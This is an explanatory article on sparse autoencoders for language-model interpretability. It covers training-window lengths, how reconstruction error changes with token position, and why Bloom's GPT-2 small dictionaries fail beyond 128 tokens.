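# Context length and token position in sparse autoencoder training

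## What is a sparse autoencoder trained on, and how long are its training texts?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to analyse the internal state of a larger one. It takes a vector of numbers from inside a language model and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Researchers hope that many of these directions stand for something a person can recognise, such as French text, a city name or a bug in code. If they do, the list of directions active at a given word is a readable description of what the model represents there.

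Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activation vectors recorded while a language model runs on ordinary text. The texts are short, usually between 64 and about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Many current models accept inputs of a hundred thousand tokens or more, and the texts people would most like to inspect with SAEs, such as long chains of reasoning and transcripts of AI agents, can be that long. An SAE trained on short texts may still work on long ones, but the training procedure doesn't guarantee it.

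### Tokens, activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the standard design for language models, turns each token into a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts read a running vector for the token, called the residual stream, and add their output to it. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still commonly studied, the residual stream has 768 entries, so a text of 100 tokens yields 100 vectors of 768 numbers after every layer. Any such recorded vector is called an activation. Some SAEs are trained on the separate outputs of the attention or MLP parts, but most of the evidence on text length concerns the residual stream.

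In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at token 50 can depend on all of tokens 1 to 50 but not on later ones. If token 50 is the word "bank", its activation at a middle layer represents "bank" after those particular 49 tokens. The same word after 5,000 tokens has a different activation, and the size of that difference matters for a dictionary built from short texts.

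### The formulas and the ways to score them

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation x with d entries, the encoder computes a much longer vector z with n entries, and the decoder turns z back into an estimate x̂ of the original:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors, and training adjusts all four. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. The columns of D form the dictionary, and each is a direction in the model's activation space. The second formula takes the columns with a non-zero entry in z, scales each by that entry, and adds them together with c. A latent is one column of the dictionary together with its activation value at each token. Many authors call it a feature, but Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, keep "feature" for the concepts that the model itself may represent, which avoids assuming that latents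 match those concepts. Some versions subtract c from x before encoding, which changes nothing essential.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(z)

The first term of the training loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second term penalises using many latents at once, and the number λ sets how much reconstruction error is allowed in exchange for using fewer latents.

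Published dictionaries differ mainly in σ and S. The ReLU version sets negative entries to zero and uses the sum of the entries of z as S, which has the side effect of shrinking the remaining values. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI developed the TopK version for language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). It keeps the k largest entries, sets the rest to zero and needs no S. The JumpReLU version gives every latent its own learned threshold, leaves values above it unchanged, sets the others to zero, and uses the number of non-zero entries as S.

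The choice between TopK and a threshold affects how trouble on long texts would show up. A TopK dictionary uses k latents at every token, so a poor fit can appear only as a larger error. A dictionary with thresholds can respond to unfamiliar activations with a larger error, a different number of active latents, or both. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) used both methods in *Llama Scope*, a set of 256 dictionaries for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They trained with TopK, then replaced it with a threshold set so that an average of 50 latents are active per token over the training text, though the number can vary from token to token.

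L0 is the number of non-zero entries in z at a token, usually averaged over many tokens. A higher L0 generally means a lower error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports figures for two dictionaries of about 16,000 latents at the same layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The one with an L0 of 38 leaves 22.6% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and the one with an L0 of 76 leaves 18.6%. An error figure is therefore hard to judge without its L0.

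The raw reconstruction error is the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖², sometimes divided by the number of entries. Raw activations can differ in size by orders of magnitude between layers, as Lieberum and colleagues note, so most papers also report a normalised error, but they use different baselines. Gao and colleagues and Lieberum and colleagues divide by the error from always predicting the average activation. This gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one no better than the average. He and colleagues divide by ‖x‖², the error from always predicting zero. Averaged over many tokens, ‖x‖² equals the variance plus the squared length of the mean activation, so this second baseline is never smaller than the first and gives the same dictionary an equal or lower normalised error. Percentages from the two conventions are therefore not directly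 comparable.

Added loss measures how much worse the model predicts the next token when x̂ replaces x and the rest of the model runs as usual. For one layer-15 dictionary in Llama Scope, the increase is 0.162. Some papers instead report the fraction of loss recovered, relative to setting the activation to zero, which makes dictionaries look better than they are. Gao and colleagues' largest GPT-4 dictionary, with 16 million latents, scores 98.2% on this measure, but GPT-4 using that dictionary's output predicts text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computation.

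Reconstruction error at token 900 measures only how well that token's vector was reconstructed, but added loss there also reflects errors at tokens 1 to 899, because later layers attend to those tokens' reconstructed vectors. Added loss could therefore rise along a text as small errors accumulate, even if no single vector became harder to reconstruct.

### From documents to training vectors

The training corpus for a sparse autoencoder is usually close to the language model's own training data. Lieberum and colleagues used text from the pretraining distribution of Gemma 1. He and colleagues sampled SlimPajama, an open collection of web pages, code, books and papers, in its original proportions.

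Documents are first cut to the training window, the maximum length of text from which the sparse autoencoder receives activations. The language model, with its weights frozen, then processes each cut text, and the software records every token's activation at the chosen layer.

Some activations are left out of the training data. He et al. put a begin-of-text token in front of each document, then exclude its activation and that of the end-of-text token. Lieberum et al. likewise skip start, end and padding tokens. In many models, the first token's activation can be far larger than the others, and a squared error gives such outliers a huge weight. For *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, the Qwen team filters out activations with extremely large norms, which it found most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of a sequence. *Massive Activations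 Confound Sparse Autoencoders* points out that the exact cutoff is unspecified. As a result, the dictionary is often not trained on the first position, even though that position is inside the training window.

Next the software pools activations from many texts and shuffles them. Lieberum and colleagues shuffle in buckets of about a million activations. Joseph Bloom's dictionaries for GPT-2 small, an early open release, used a buffer of about 500,000 tokens. According to the model card, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, the pipeline refilled and reshuffled the buffer whenever training had used half of it. The SAE then receives random batches from the pool, 4,096 vectors at a time in Gemma Scope, and an optimiser adjusts its weights to lower the loss. Bloom's run used 300 million tokens, each Gemma Scope run used 4 to 16 billion, and OpenAI's largest used 40 billion.

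By this stage, a batch contains no record of which document a vector came from, how far into the text it was, or what preceded it, and the loss has no term for any of these. Position can therefore affect the dictionary only if activations differ from one position to another. If activations at token 5,000 looked like those at token 500, a dictionary trained on 1,024-token texts would reconstruct them equally well. If they contain directions that never entered the training pool, the dictionary has no columns for those directions and will approximate them with the columns it has.

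Which positions enter the pool depends on how a team fits documents into the window, and there are several ways to do it.

Truncation keeps the start of each document and discards the rest, as in Llama Scope. A 300-token page contributes no activations past position 300, so the pool contains more activations from low positions than from high ones. All of them also come from the beginnings of documents, such as titles, introductions and import statements.

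Other pipelines cut a long document into consecutive chunks and run the model on each one separately. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) used fixed-length chunks to train dictionaries for two small Qwen3 models with the open-source library sparsify. With chunking, the training data can include text from the middle of a book, but the position index restarts at zero in each chunk, and the model processes the chunk without the text that came before it.

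Packing joins short documents end to end, with a separator between them, until they fill the context window. This makes every position equally common, but a token's position then indicates less reliably how much of its own document precedes it. For example, the token at index 900 may be the twentieth word of a recipe that follows an unrelated court ruling. The model also attends to the ruling unless the code blocks attention across the boundary.

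Padding fills the unused end of a window with dummy tokens. Padding on the right does not affect the real tokens, because they cannot attend to later tokens and their indices stay the same. Padding on the left raises the index of every real token unless the code corrects for it. Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope all exclude padding activations from training. None of these methods produces an index beyond the end of the window.

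### Published training windows

The clearest records of training text length are from 2024. Gao and colleagues used texts of 64 tokens for all their experiments, on both GPT-2 small and GPT-4. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of dictionaries, lists a context size of 128 tokens for Bloom's release in its *0-RES-JB* entry. The work by He and colleagues used texts of 1,024 tokens.

The training windows of the two large suites that followed are harder to determine. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained dictionaries for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. They evaluated the finished dictionaries on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, but their main text doesn't give a training window. The training section of *Qwen-Scope* covers the data source, the value of k and the outlier filter, but not the training window.

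| Dictionaries | Release | Training window (tokens) | Model context window (tokens) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 small | 2024 (historical) | 64 | 1,024 | Gao and colleagues |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 2024 (historical) | 64 | 8,192 (standard version at launch) | Gao and colleagues |
| Joseph Bloom, GPT-2 small | 2024 (historical) | 128 | 1,024 | Neuronpedia |
| Llama Scope, Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 (historical) | 1,024 | 131,072 | He and colleagues |
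| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 | 2024 (historical) | Not in the main text; evaluation at 1,024 | 8,192 | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 | December 2025 | Not in the main text; evaluation at 1,024 | 32,768 (270M and 1B models); 131,072 (larger ones) | McDougall and colleagues |
| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | May 2026 | Not in the training section | 32,768 (Qwen3 base models) | *Qwen-Scope* |

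The model context windows are the developers' published figures. For both OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionaries and Llama Scope, the training window is 1/128 of the model's context window. For the GPT-2 releases, the ratios are 1/16 and 1/8.

For the Gemma suites, the natural guess is a training context length of 1,024 tokens, because both teams used that length in their evaluations and McDougall and colleagues largely kept the 2024 training method, including the shuffling. For Qwen-Scope, there is no evaluation length on which to base a guess. Outsiders cannot work out the distribution of document lengths from the data either, since *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the training data of all three suites as proprietary. Smaller projects sometimes disclose more. The model card of a community release, *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*, gives a context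 length of 512 tokens and about 50 million training tokens.

Text length is often left out. When He and colleagues compared their suite with three others, their table listed training data, layer, site, width and activation function, but not text length. Evaluations also use short texts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests dozens of released dictionaries on stretches of 128 tokens, and the headline scores in both Gemma papers come from stretches of 1,024. A good published score is therefore evidence of how a dictionary performs on short texts, and someone who wants to use it on a 50,000-token transcript needs other evidence.

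### Why the windows are short

One reason to use short training texts is that they require less computation. Attention compares each token with every token before it, so the computation per token and the memory needed for a forward pass both rise with the length of the text. An SAE needs a certain number of activations (billions for the larger suites), and a thousand texts of 1,000 tokens supply as many as one text of a million tokens, with less computation.

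Storing activations then tends to fix the context length. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that 8 billion activations from a single site and layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 TiB. They stored theirs on disk anyway, because keeping activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. Every dictionary that a team trains on such stored activations uses the context length of the original run, and switching to a longer one would mean regenerating all the activations.

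The other reason is that activations from the same document tend to resemble one another, which is why He and colleagues shuffle theirs. The SAE learns less from a batch full of near-duplicates than from a varied one, and at any given pool size, longer texts make the problem worse. A pool of a million activations holds about 15,600 texts of 64 tokens, or about 980 texts of 1,024 tokens. At 131,072 tokens per text, it holds fewer than eight, and a batch of 4,096 vectors would average more than 500 from each. A larger pool would fix this but would need more memory or disk space. It is unclear how much shuffling is enough. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that a perfect shuffle would have helped them little, but say they did not check this systematically.

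Both reasons concern the resources needed to collect activations and the variety within a batch, so they are not evidence that activations from long texts resemble those from short ones.

### Three things that "longer input" can mean

A token deep in a long document differs from the tokens in a training pool in up to three ways: it has a higher position index, more text precedes it, and it comes from a different kind of document. Reports of a dictionary "failing on long contexts" often don't distinguish between these differences, although they have different causes.

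The effect of a higher token index depends on how the model encodes position. GPT-2 uses a learned absolute position embedding, a table with one trained vector for each of its 1,024 positions. It adds the vector for each token's position to the token's own vector before the first layer, so the residual stream contains position information from the start, and later layers can preserve it.

Pythia, Llama and Gemma use rotary position encoding. It rotates each token's query and key vectors, which determine how strongly tokens attend to one another, by an angle that grows with the token's index. The attention score between two tokens then depends on the distance between them, and the encoding adds nothing directly to the residual stream.

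Suppose a 100-token passage is renumbered to start at index 500 instead of 0, with no text in front of it. In GPT-2, every token then gets a different position vector. A dictionary trained on the first 128 positions has never had to reconstruct activations built on those vectors, which is a plausible reason GPT-2 dictionaries fail past their training length. In a model with purely rotary encoding, the distances within the passage stay the same, so the attention scores stay the same, and so do the activations, apart from rounding. For such a model, higher indices alone don't create a gap in the dictionary's training, but longer distances between tokens do, and those require longer texts.

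The second gap is the greater amount of preceding text, and it exists under either encoding. A clause 5,000 tokens into a contract may depend on a definition near the start. An agent's latest command may make sense only in light of three earlier failed attempts. A model that tracks such facts may have directions for them in its residual stream, and a window of 64 or 1,024 tokens will contain few examples or none. Attention also has more tokens to spread over, which could change the activations even at words that don't depend on distant text.

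The third gap is a difference in content. Texts that reach tens of thousands of tokens are novels, legal filings, code repositories and logs, while a corpus of web pages consists mostly of shorter texts of other kinds. A sparse autoencoder may reconstruct activations from a server log paragraph badly even if the model processes the paragraph alone, from index zero. Lieberum and colleagues found differences of this sort, with no change in length, when they evaluated their dictionaries on subsets of the Pile, a large mixed corpus. Added loss was lowest on formulaic mathematics problems and highest on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings. They attributed the Europarl result to mostly English training data.

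To separate the gaps, researchers could run the same passage four times: alone, alone with renumbered positions, after unrelated filler text, and after the text that originally preceded it. Poor reconstruction in the first run suggests that the content is responsible. A change in the second run shows the effect of the position index, and the difference between the last two shows how much depends on the content of the earlier text. The more common method is to plot error against position across a set of long documents. If every document is long enough to supply every position, the mix of documents stays constant along the curve, but the position index and the amount of preceding text still increase together, and the opening of a document is still a different kind of writing from its middle.

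## How does reconstruction error change with position inside the training window?

Reconstruction error depends on position even in texts no longer than the training window. It is lowest for the first few words and then rises, quickly at first. A dictionary that does worse at token 5,000 than at token 50 has therefore not necessarily failed, since part of the gap may come from the rise that occurs within the training window. Google DeepMind and OpenAI made the main measurements of this pattern in 2024. Both teams found later tokens harder to reconstruct, but they measured error differently, which affects what we can conclude from their curves.

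### Gemma Scope's curves

Language models predict later tokens better than early ones because they have more context. Lieberum and colleagues therefore checked whether their dictionaries' behavior also varies with position. They repeated their standard evaluation on texts of 1,024 tokens, again excluding start, end and padding tokens, but averaged the results separately at each position. They published one curve each for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, all for dictionaries with about 131,000 latents and the same sparsity penalty.

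For attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, error starts close to zero and climbs steeply over the first few tokens. For attention outputs, it keeps rising but is almost flat after about 100 tokens. For MLP outputs, it peaks around the tenth token and then drifts slightly down. For the residual stream, it rises throughout and levels off more slowly than for attention outputs. Lieberum and colleagues report similar shapes for other models, layers, dictionary widths and sparsity penalties.

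Their explanation for the contrast is a reasonable guess. Attention is most useful for tracking long-range dependencies, which matter more once there is a lot of earlier text. Much of what MLP layers do is recognise short local patterns, such as common phrases, and ten tokens are enough for that.

These shapes complicate comparisons between short and long texts. The first ten tokens make up 8% of a 128-token text but only 1% of a 1,024-token text. If those tokens are unusually easy to reconstruct, a dictionary's average error will be higher on the longer texts even if all later positions are equally hard. For the same reason, it is fairer to compare error beyond the training window with error near the end of the window than with the window's average. This comparison is still imperfect for the residual stream, where error may still be rising when the window ends.

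The mix of documents may also change with position. Lieberum and colleagues masked padding, which suggests that some of their texts were shorter than 1,024 tokens and were missing from the averages at later positions.

The effect of position on added loss is much less clear. Lieberum and colleagues found the measurements too noisy to establish one, though added loss looks slightly lower for the first few tokens, particularly in the residual stream. Some noise is expected because their standard evaluation uses 2,048 texts, so each position's average includes at most 2,048 tokens, while the overall score averages about two million. If added loss varied from token to token with a standard deviation of 1 (an assumed figure), the standard error at each position would be about 0.02, which is large relative to a total added loss like the 0.162 reported for one Llama Scope dictionary. Noise of that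 size could easily hide a modest upward trend.

### OpenAI's curve and the unusual first token

Gao and colleagues report in an appendix that tokens at later positions are harder to reconstruct. Their texts are only 64 tokens long, so their curve covers just the early positions, where Gemma Scope's curves are steepest or have just begun to flatten.

They also found that the first position has far lower normalised error than any other, yet replacing its activation with the reconstruction harms the model's prediction there more than at other positions. In GPT-2 small, this happens at the layers where the first token's activation is more than ten times as long as the others, which is every layer except the early ones and the last.

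An example shows how the two results fit together. Suppose an ordinary activation has length 1 and the first token's activation has length 20. Nearly all of that length lies in one direction that is the same in every text, and a part of length 1 carries information about the word. The squared lengths are 400 for the whole vector and 1 for the informative part. A dictionary that reproduces the shared direction perfectly but loses all information about the word therefore has a relative squared error of 1/400, or 0.25%, which would be very low for an ordinary token.

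The shared direction is still useful because its huge activation at the first token serves as a default target for attention, which tends to fall there when later tokens have nothing better to attend to. Gao and colleagues suggest that this large component matters for predictions at other tokens but not at the first token itself, and that the final layer may subtract it. They did not test this directly, but their findings are consistent with it.

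Gemma Scope's lower added loss over "the first few tokens" is compatible with this result because Lieberum and colleagues masked the begin-of-text token, which occupies the first position. Their curve therefore starts with the ordinary tokens after it.

### How the choice of metric changes the curve

The same dictionary's error curve can rise or fall with position, depending on what the error is divided by. Suppose the average squared error is 20 at position 10 and 30 at position 500, while the activations' average squared distance from the mean (their variance) is 100 at position 10 and 200 at position 500. If each error is divided by the variance at its own position, the result falls from 0.20 to 0.15. Most positions in a long text resemble position 500, so the variance pooled over all tokens is about 200. If both errors are divided by that pooled variance, the result rises from about 0.10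 to 0.15.

| Measure | Position 10 | Position 500 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw squared error | 20 | 30 | Rises |
| Error divided by the variance at the same position | 20% | 15% | Falls |
| Error divided by the pooled variance | 10% | 15% | Rises |

Raw error measures how much of the activation the reconstruction misses. Dividing it by the variance at the same position gives the share missed, which is more relevant to someone reading the latents. Dividing by a variance pooled across positions expresses the error as a percentage but leaves the shape of the curve unchanged, because it divides the error at every position by the same number.

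Gemma Scope's fraction of variance unexplained divides the error at every position by the same pooled variance, and McDougall and colleagues kept this baseline for Gemma Scope 2. Both teams also rescaled activations by one fixed number during training, which doesn't change the shape of the error curve either. Part of the rise in Gemma Scope's residual-stream curve could therefore come from activations that grow or spread out along the text, even if the share of variance left unexplained at each position stays constant. The MLP curve is less prone to this problem because Lieberum and colleagues recorded MLP outputs after a normalisation step that gives every vector roughly the same size. Unlike the residual-stream curve, the MLP curve does not keep rising.

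Gao and colleagues at OpenAI came closer to measuring the share of each activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Before computing the error, they subtracted the mean of each activation's entries and scaled the result to length one, so the error cannot rise just because activations are longer at later positions. Their result is therefore better evidence that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, though only up to token 64.

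It also matters whether the baseline is the mean activation or zero. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) built an SAE variant that splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a new part. When they scored the two parts separately on web text, two standard scores gave opposite rankings. The predictable part had a much lower normalised error (0.49 against 4.28), but it also explained less of the variance (17% against 66%). They explain this by saying that the slow-moving contextual signal dominates the normalised error, while variance reflects what changes from token to token. A plot of error against position may therefore look different depending on which score is used.

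Including the first token can distort the measured error when that error is divided by the average squared length of the activations. If the first token's activation is 100 times as long as the others, its squared length is 10,000 times theirs. This raises the average squared length to about 157 times the ordinary value in a 64-token text, but only about 11 times in a 1,024-token text. A dictionary that reconstructs the first token almost perfectly and misses 20% of every other activation would then appear to miss 0.13% on the short texts and 1.9% on the long ones, a nearly 15-fold increase caused only by text length.

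Real models come close to this. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) describes tokens whose activation vectors are ten to a hundred times as long as any others. In layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than 0.1% of tokens account for essentially all of the squared reconstruction error. The Qwen-2.5-7B dictionaries trained for *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* explain 99.96% of the variance overall but miss 33% of the variance outside a single dominant direction.

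Dropping the first position fixes this only in some models. According to the same paper, it cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Qwen3-8B sometimes has a second oversized token in a text, such as the first content word after a short opening token, which would appear as a spike near the start of a position curve. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* handles this by excluding every token whose squared length is more than 20 times the layer's median. Scaling each token to unit length, as OpenAI did, also works well. For one OpenAI dictionary for GPT-2, the error share outside the dominant direction is 10.9 times the overall figure on the original activations, but only 1.03 times on the scaled ones.

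### Do later tokens carry more features?

Gao and colleagues suggest that later tokens are harder to reconstruct because the residual stream there contains more features. At the start of a story, the residual stream at the word "it" represents little beyond the word itself. After 500 tokens, it may also represent what "it" refers to, who is speaking, the topic and the tone.

This would be a particular problem for a TopK dictionary, which can use only k latents on any token. If each activation were a sum of equally large, perpendicular features, and each latent captured exactly one of them, then with k = 32 a token with 40 features would lose 8, or 20% of its squared length, and a token with 64 features would lose half. Real features differ in size and the dictionary would drop the smallest, so the real loss would be smaller. Position itself also takes up some of the k latents, since the densest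 latents in OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries mark a token's position in the text.

A fixed number of active latents can't fully explain the rise in error, because Gemma Scope's dictionaries use thresholds instead of a fixed k and their residual-stream error also rises. More features could still raise the error in these dictionaries, because each latent captures its feature imperfectly and features below the threshold are left out. If the hypothesis is right, the average number of active latents should increase with position. Lieberum and colleagues plotted error and added loss by position, but not the number of active latents.

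The best later evidence for the hypothesis comes from Lubana and colleagues. At each position, they collected activations from many texts and estimated their intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the activations vary. The estimate rose steadily with position in two language models but stayed almost flat in an artificial comparison signal whose statistics do not change over time. They point out that standard SAEs instead assume that about the same number of latents is needed at every position.

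They also prove that when the budget is at or below the local dimension, the dictionary can keep its reconstruction error low only by switching to different latents for activations that are almost identical. Reconstruction error doesn't measure this switching, so the error curve can stay flat even if the latents become less consistent later in the text.

However, intrinsic dimension measures variety across texts, which is not quite the same as the number of features in one activation. At the first position after the begin-of-text token, every text that opens with "The" produces the same activation, because the model has received the same input. Two-word openings also recur often, but by the twentieth token almost every text is unique. Variety would increase over this stretch even if each activation contained the same number of features, and a dictionary would reconstruct the early activations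 easily because they appeared many times in its training data.

*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) supports this rival explanation. The more common a short sequence of tokens is, the lower its reconstruction error and the fewer latents are active. Activations in running text also remain very similar to single-token activations, often to that of the token being processed. The opening of a text is the extreme case, where the activation depends on only one or two tokens.

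I think repetition better explains the error on the first handful of tokens, and accumulating context better explains the slow rise that follows. Repetition can explain little after a few dozen tokens, yet the residual-stream error keeps rising. The difference between attention and MLP outputs also fits, since attention brings in earlier context. Counting active latents wouldn't separate the two explanations, because both predict fewer at the start. A better test would compare the error on the same common phrase, such as "at the end of the", near the start of a text and several hundred tokens in. If the error is equal, familiarity with the phrase is enough to explain it, but if it is higher at the later position, the surrounding context has made the activation harder to reconstruct.

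Another weakness of counting active latents is that a higher count later in a text may not indicate richer content. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a dictionary that carries latent activity forward from earlier tokens, so more latents are active on each token than in a standard design. Most of the extra activity consists of small leftovers that add little to the reconstruction.

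### Newer dictionaries

Similar curves do not seem to have been published in 2025 or 2026, although they could exist in a blog post or forum thread. Gemma Scope 2 has none. McDougall and colleagues instead report added loss and variance unexplained as averages over all positions in their 1,024-token texts. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* averages the same two kinds of measure over both positions and layers. Lubana and colleagues make an argument about change over time but report reconstruction scores by type of text (stories, web pages and code). In 2024, He and colleagues tested Llama Scope on texts of up to 8,192 tokens, but most of that range lies outside the training window.

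For Gemma 3, Qwen3 and other recent models, the usual rise in error within the training window is therefore extrapolated from older models. Measuring how error changes with position in these models would take little extra work, because an evaluation already computes an error for every token before averaging.

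## Why did GPT-2 dictionaries fail beyond the 128 tokens they were trained on?

Joseph Bloom's dictionaries for GPT-2 small work well on the first 128 tokens of a text but break down soon afterwards. Their error rises gradually within the training window and much more beyond it. On long texts, some of the dictionaries make GPT-2's predictions almost useless. The cause is fairly clear at the first layer. GPT-2 adds a separate trained vector to each token for its position, and the dictionaries were never trained on the vectors for positions past 128. Researchers disagree about how much this explains the failure at later layers.

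### A failed replication

Bloom released the dictionaries in February 2024 with the post *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Each of the twelve dictionaries was trained on the input to one of the model's layers, so "layer 0" means the residual stream before any attention or MLP has acted on it. GPT-2 small has a prediction loss of about 3.3 on OpenWebText, the collection of web pages he trained the dictionaries on. He reported losses between 3.32 and 3.57 when a dictionary's reconstructions replaced the activations at one layer.

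Sam Marks, who was also training dictionaries, tried to reproduce these numbers with his own evaluation code. He picked layers 1 and 7 more or less at random and got far worse losses.

| Layer | Loss reported by Bloom | Loss measured by Marks on OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 6.45 |
| 7 | 3.45 | 4.38 |
| No dictionary | 3.3 | about 3.3 |

The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. A loss of 3.3 corresponds to a typical probability of 3.7%, and a loss of 6.45 to 0.16%. The layer-1 dictionary did almost no damage according to Bloom's figures, but it made the correct token about 23 times less likely according to Marks's.

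Marks thought the error was equally likely to be in his code or in Bloom's. In the comments on Bloom's post, Bloom put the probability of a simple bug at 80%. His leading candidates were that Marks had recorded the wrong activations, used heavily padded texts or used a different dataset. Marks had started with other data, but switching to OpenWebText didn't help. The two also compared how their programs handled the decoder's constant term, which turned out not to matter.

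Logan Riggs, another sparse autoencoder researcher, found the answer after loading Bloom's dictionaries himself. His results were similar to Bloom's, except that performance dropped markedly after 128 tokens. In his evaluation, Bloom had cut every text to 128 tokens, the same length as in training, while Marks had computed the loss on texts of any length. When Marks cut his texts to 128 tokens too, he reproduced Bloom's results.

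Marks's L0 at layer 1 was 15, close to Bloom's 14.7, although later tests showed L0 rising sharply on long texts. His code probably measured L0 on short texts and only the loss on long ones.

Bloom said the effect of length surprised him. Marks plotted the same curve for one of his own dictionaries, which was trained on Pythia-70M activations from texts of up to 128 tokens, and saw no such collapse. Pythia-70M uses rotary position embeddings, so he suspected that GPT-2's learned position embeddings were the cause. He also suggested that developers report added loss at both the training length and arbitrary lengths, because anyone who used Bloom's dictionaries on ordinary text would soon have problems they couldn't have predicted from the headline numbers.

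### Which positions and layers fail

Later that month, *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (Anders, 2024) tested all twelve dictionaries at each token position. It ran 100,000 tokens of OpenWebText through GPT-2 small in texts of 1,024 tokens, the longest the model accepts. Each position's average therefore comes from about 98 tokens, one from each text, which is too few to show small differences between neighbouring positions but enough to show a large failure.

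Anders measured L0, the squared reconstruction error and the sum of the latents' activations at each position. He measured the added loss in separate runs, one layer at a time. All four measures follow ordinary trends up to about token 128 and then, in his word, "explode".

Within the training window, a dictionary that uses more latents usually reconstructs better. Past the window, Bloom's dictionaries use many more latents (a higher L0) but reconstruct worse, so the extra latents must be contributing mostly wrong directions. If the dictionaries only lacked a few directions for late positions, they would be more likely to leave latents inactive than to activate many more.

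How abruptly the dictionaries fail depends on the layer. The last layer's dictionary works reasonably well until about token 200, while the layer-0 dictionary is only really good up to 128. Layers 1 to 4 do worst at late positions. Anders initially missed the difference in where failure begins by checking only positions that are powers of two, which skip from 128 to 256, where every layer looked terrible. The difference became visible after Riggs suggested plotting every position.

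Growth in activation length across positions doesn't explain the failure, though it might explain part of Gemma Scope's residual-stream curve. Anders found that GPT-2's activations are very slightly shorter at late positions than at early ones. Activations do get longer from layer to layer, so the same percentage error produces a larger raw error in later layers. Early layers still have larger raw errors past the 128-token window, so the gap in percentage error is even wider. Layer 0 is a partial exception because its activations are about ten times shorter than those of any later layer, so even a complete failure there produces a modest raw error.

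Anders also used two benchmarks to test a more practical task. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a short passage. In the Children's Book Test, it reads twenty sentences of a story and fills in a missing word in a further sentence, which makes the input long compared with a 128-token window. He used 1,000 questions from each benchmark and replaced one layer's activations at a time.

| Benchmark | GPT-2 small alone | With an early-layer dictionary | With a late-layer dictionary |
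|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (short passages) | 26.6% correct | Little change | Clear drop |
| Children's Book Test (long passages) | 41.9% correct | About 0% | About two thirds of the original accuracy |

The ranking of layers by damage reverses between short and long passages. Early-layer dictionaries do the least damage on short passages, which fits Bloom's loss table, and the most on long ones. The two benchmarks also differ in subject matter and question format, so they don't isolate the effect of length on their own, but the results agree with the OpenWebText curves, where all the text comes from the same source.

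Some of the damage on the Children's Book Test may have another cause. In roughly layers 2 to 5, Anders found a cluster of questions where activations were unusually large and the reconstructions were especially harmful. He couldn't tell whether those questions were unusual in some other way. He also found a few layer-0 latents that were active on almost every question and never coincided with an improvement in the model's answer. Such latents would be expected if the dictionary responds to something common to all late positions.

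### The mechanism at layer 0

Layer 0 is the best place to look for the cause because its input is so simple. For a token t at position i, the activation is

x = e(t) + p(i)

where e(t) is the token's embedding and p(i) is the position embedding. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and 1,024 positions, so there are about 51 million possible activations, and a researcher can generate any of them without running the model on text.

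In July 2024, Chughtai and Lau studied Bloom's layer-0 dictionary in *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*. It was an informal project of a few days, but its set-up isolates the effect of position unusually well. No attention has taken place yet, so the preceding text cannot affect the dictionary's input x, and every token can appear at every position. Any failure at late positions must therefore come from the positional embedding p(i), not from the longer context or different subject matter that usually accompany long texts.

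To find latents that depend on position, they averaged each latent's activation over all possible tokens at each position, then took the highest of these averages as the latent's score. The score is high for a latent that fires on any token near position 50, and low for one that fires on the word "dog", since its activation is zero for nearly every other token.

Only about 50 of the 24,576 latents had high scores, and their activations varied little from token to token. The rest represented the tokens themselves. Chughtai and Lau found almost no overlap between the two groups, though they didn't expect so little overlap in later layers, where attention mixes the two kinds of information.

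About 50 latents cover 128 positions. Each of the first few positions has its own latent, sometimes several, while later positions share latents that cover a range. Neighbouring position embeddings point in nearly the same direction, so separate latents for positions 90 and 91 would barely improve the reconstruction, and the sparsity penalty discourages such near-duplicates.

Yedidia found in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* that three dimensions capture about 90% of the variance among GPT-2 small's position embeddings. In those dimensions, the embeddings form a helix, with the early positions further apart. The token embeddings lie mostly outside this space, so position and token information interfere little within the range that the dictionary was trained on.

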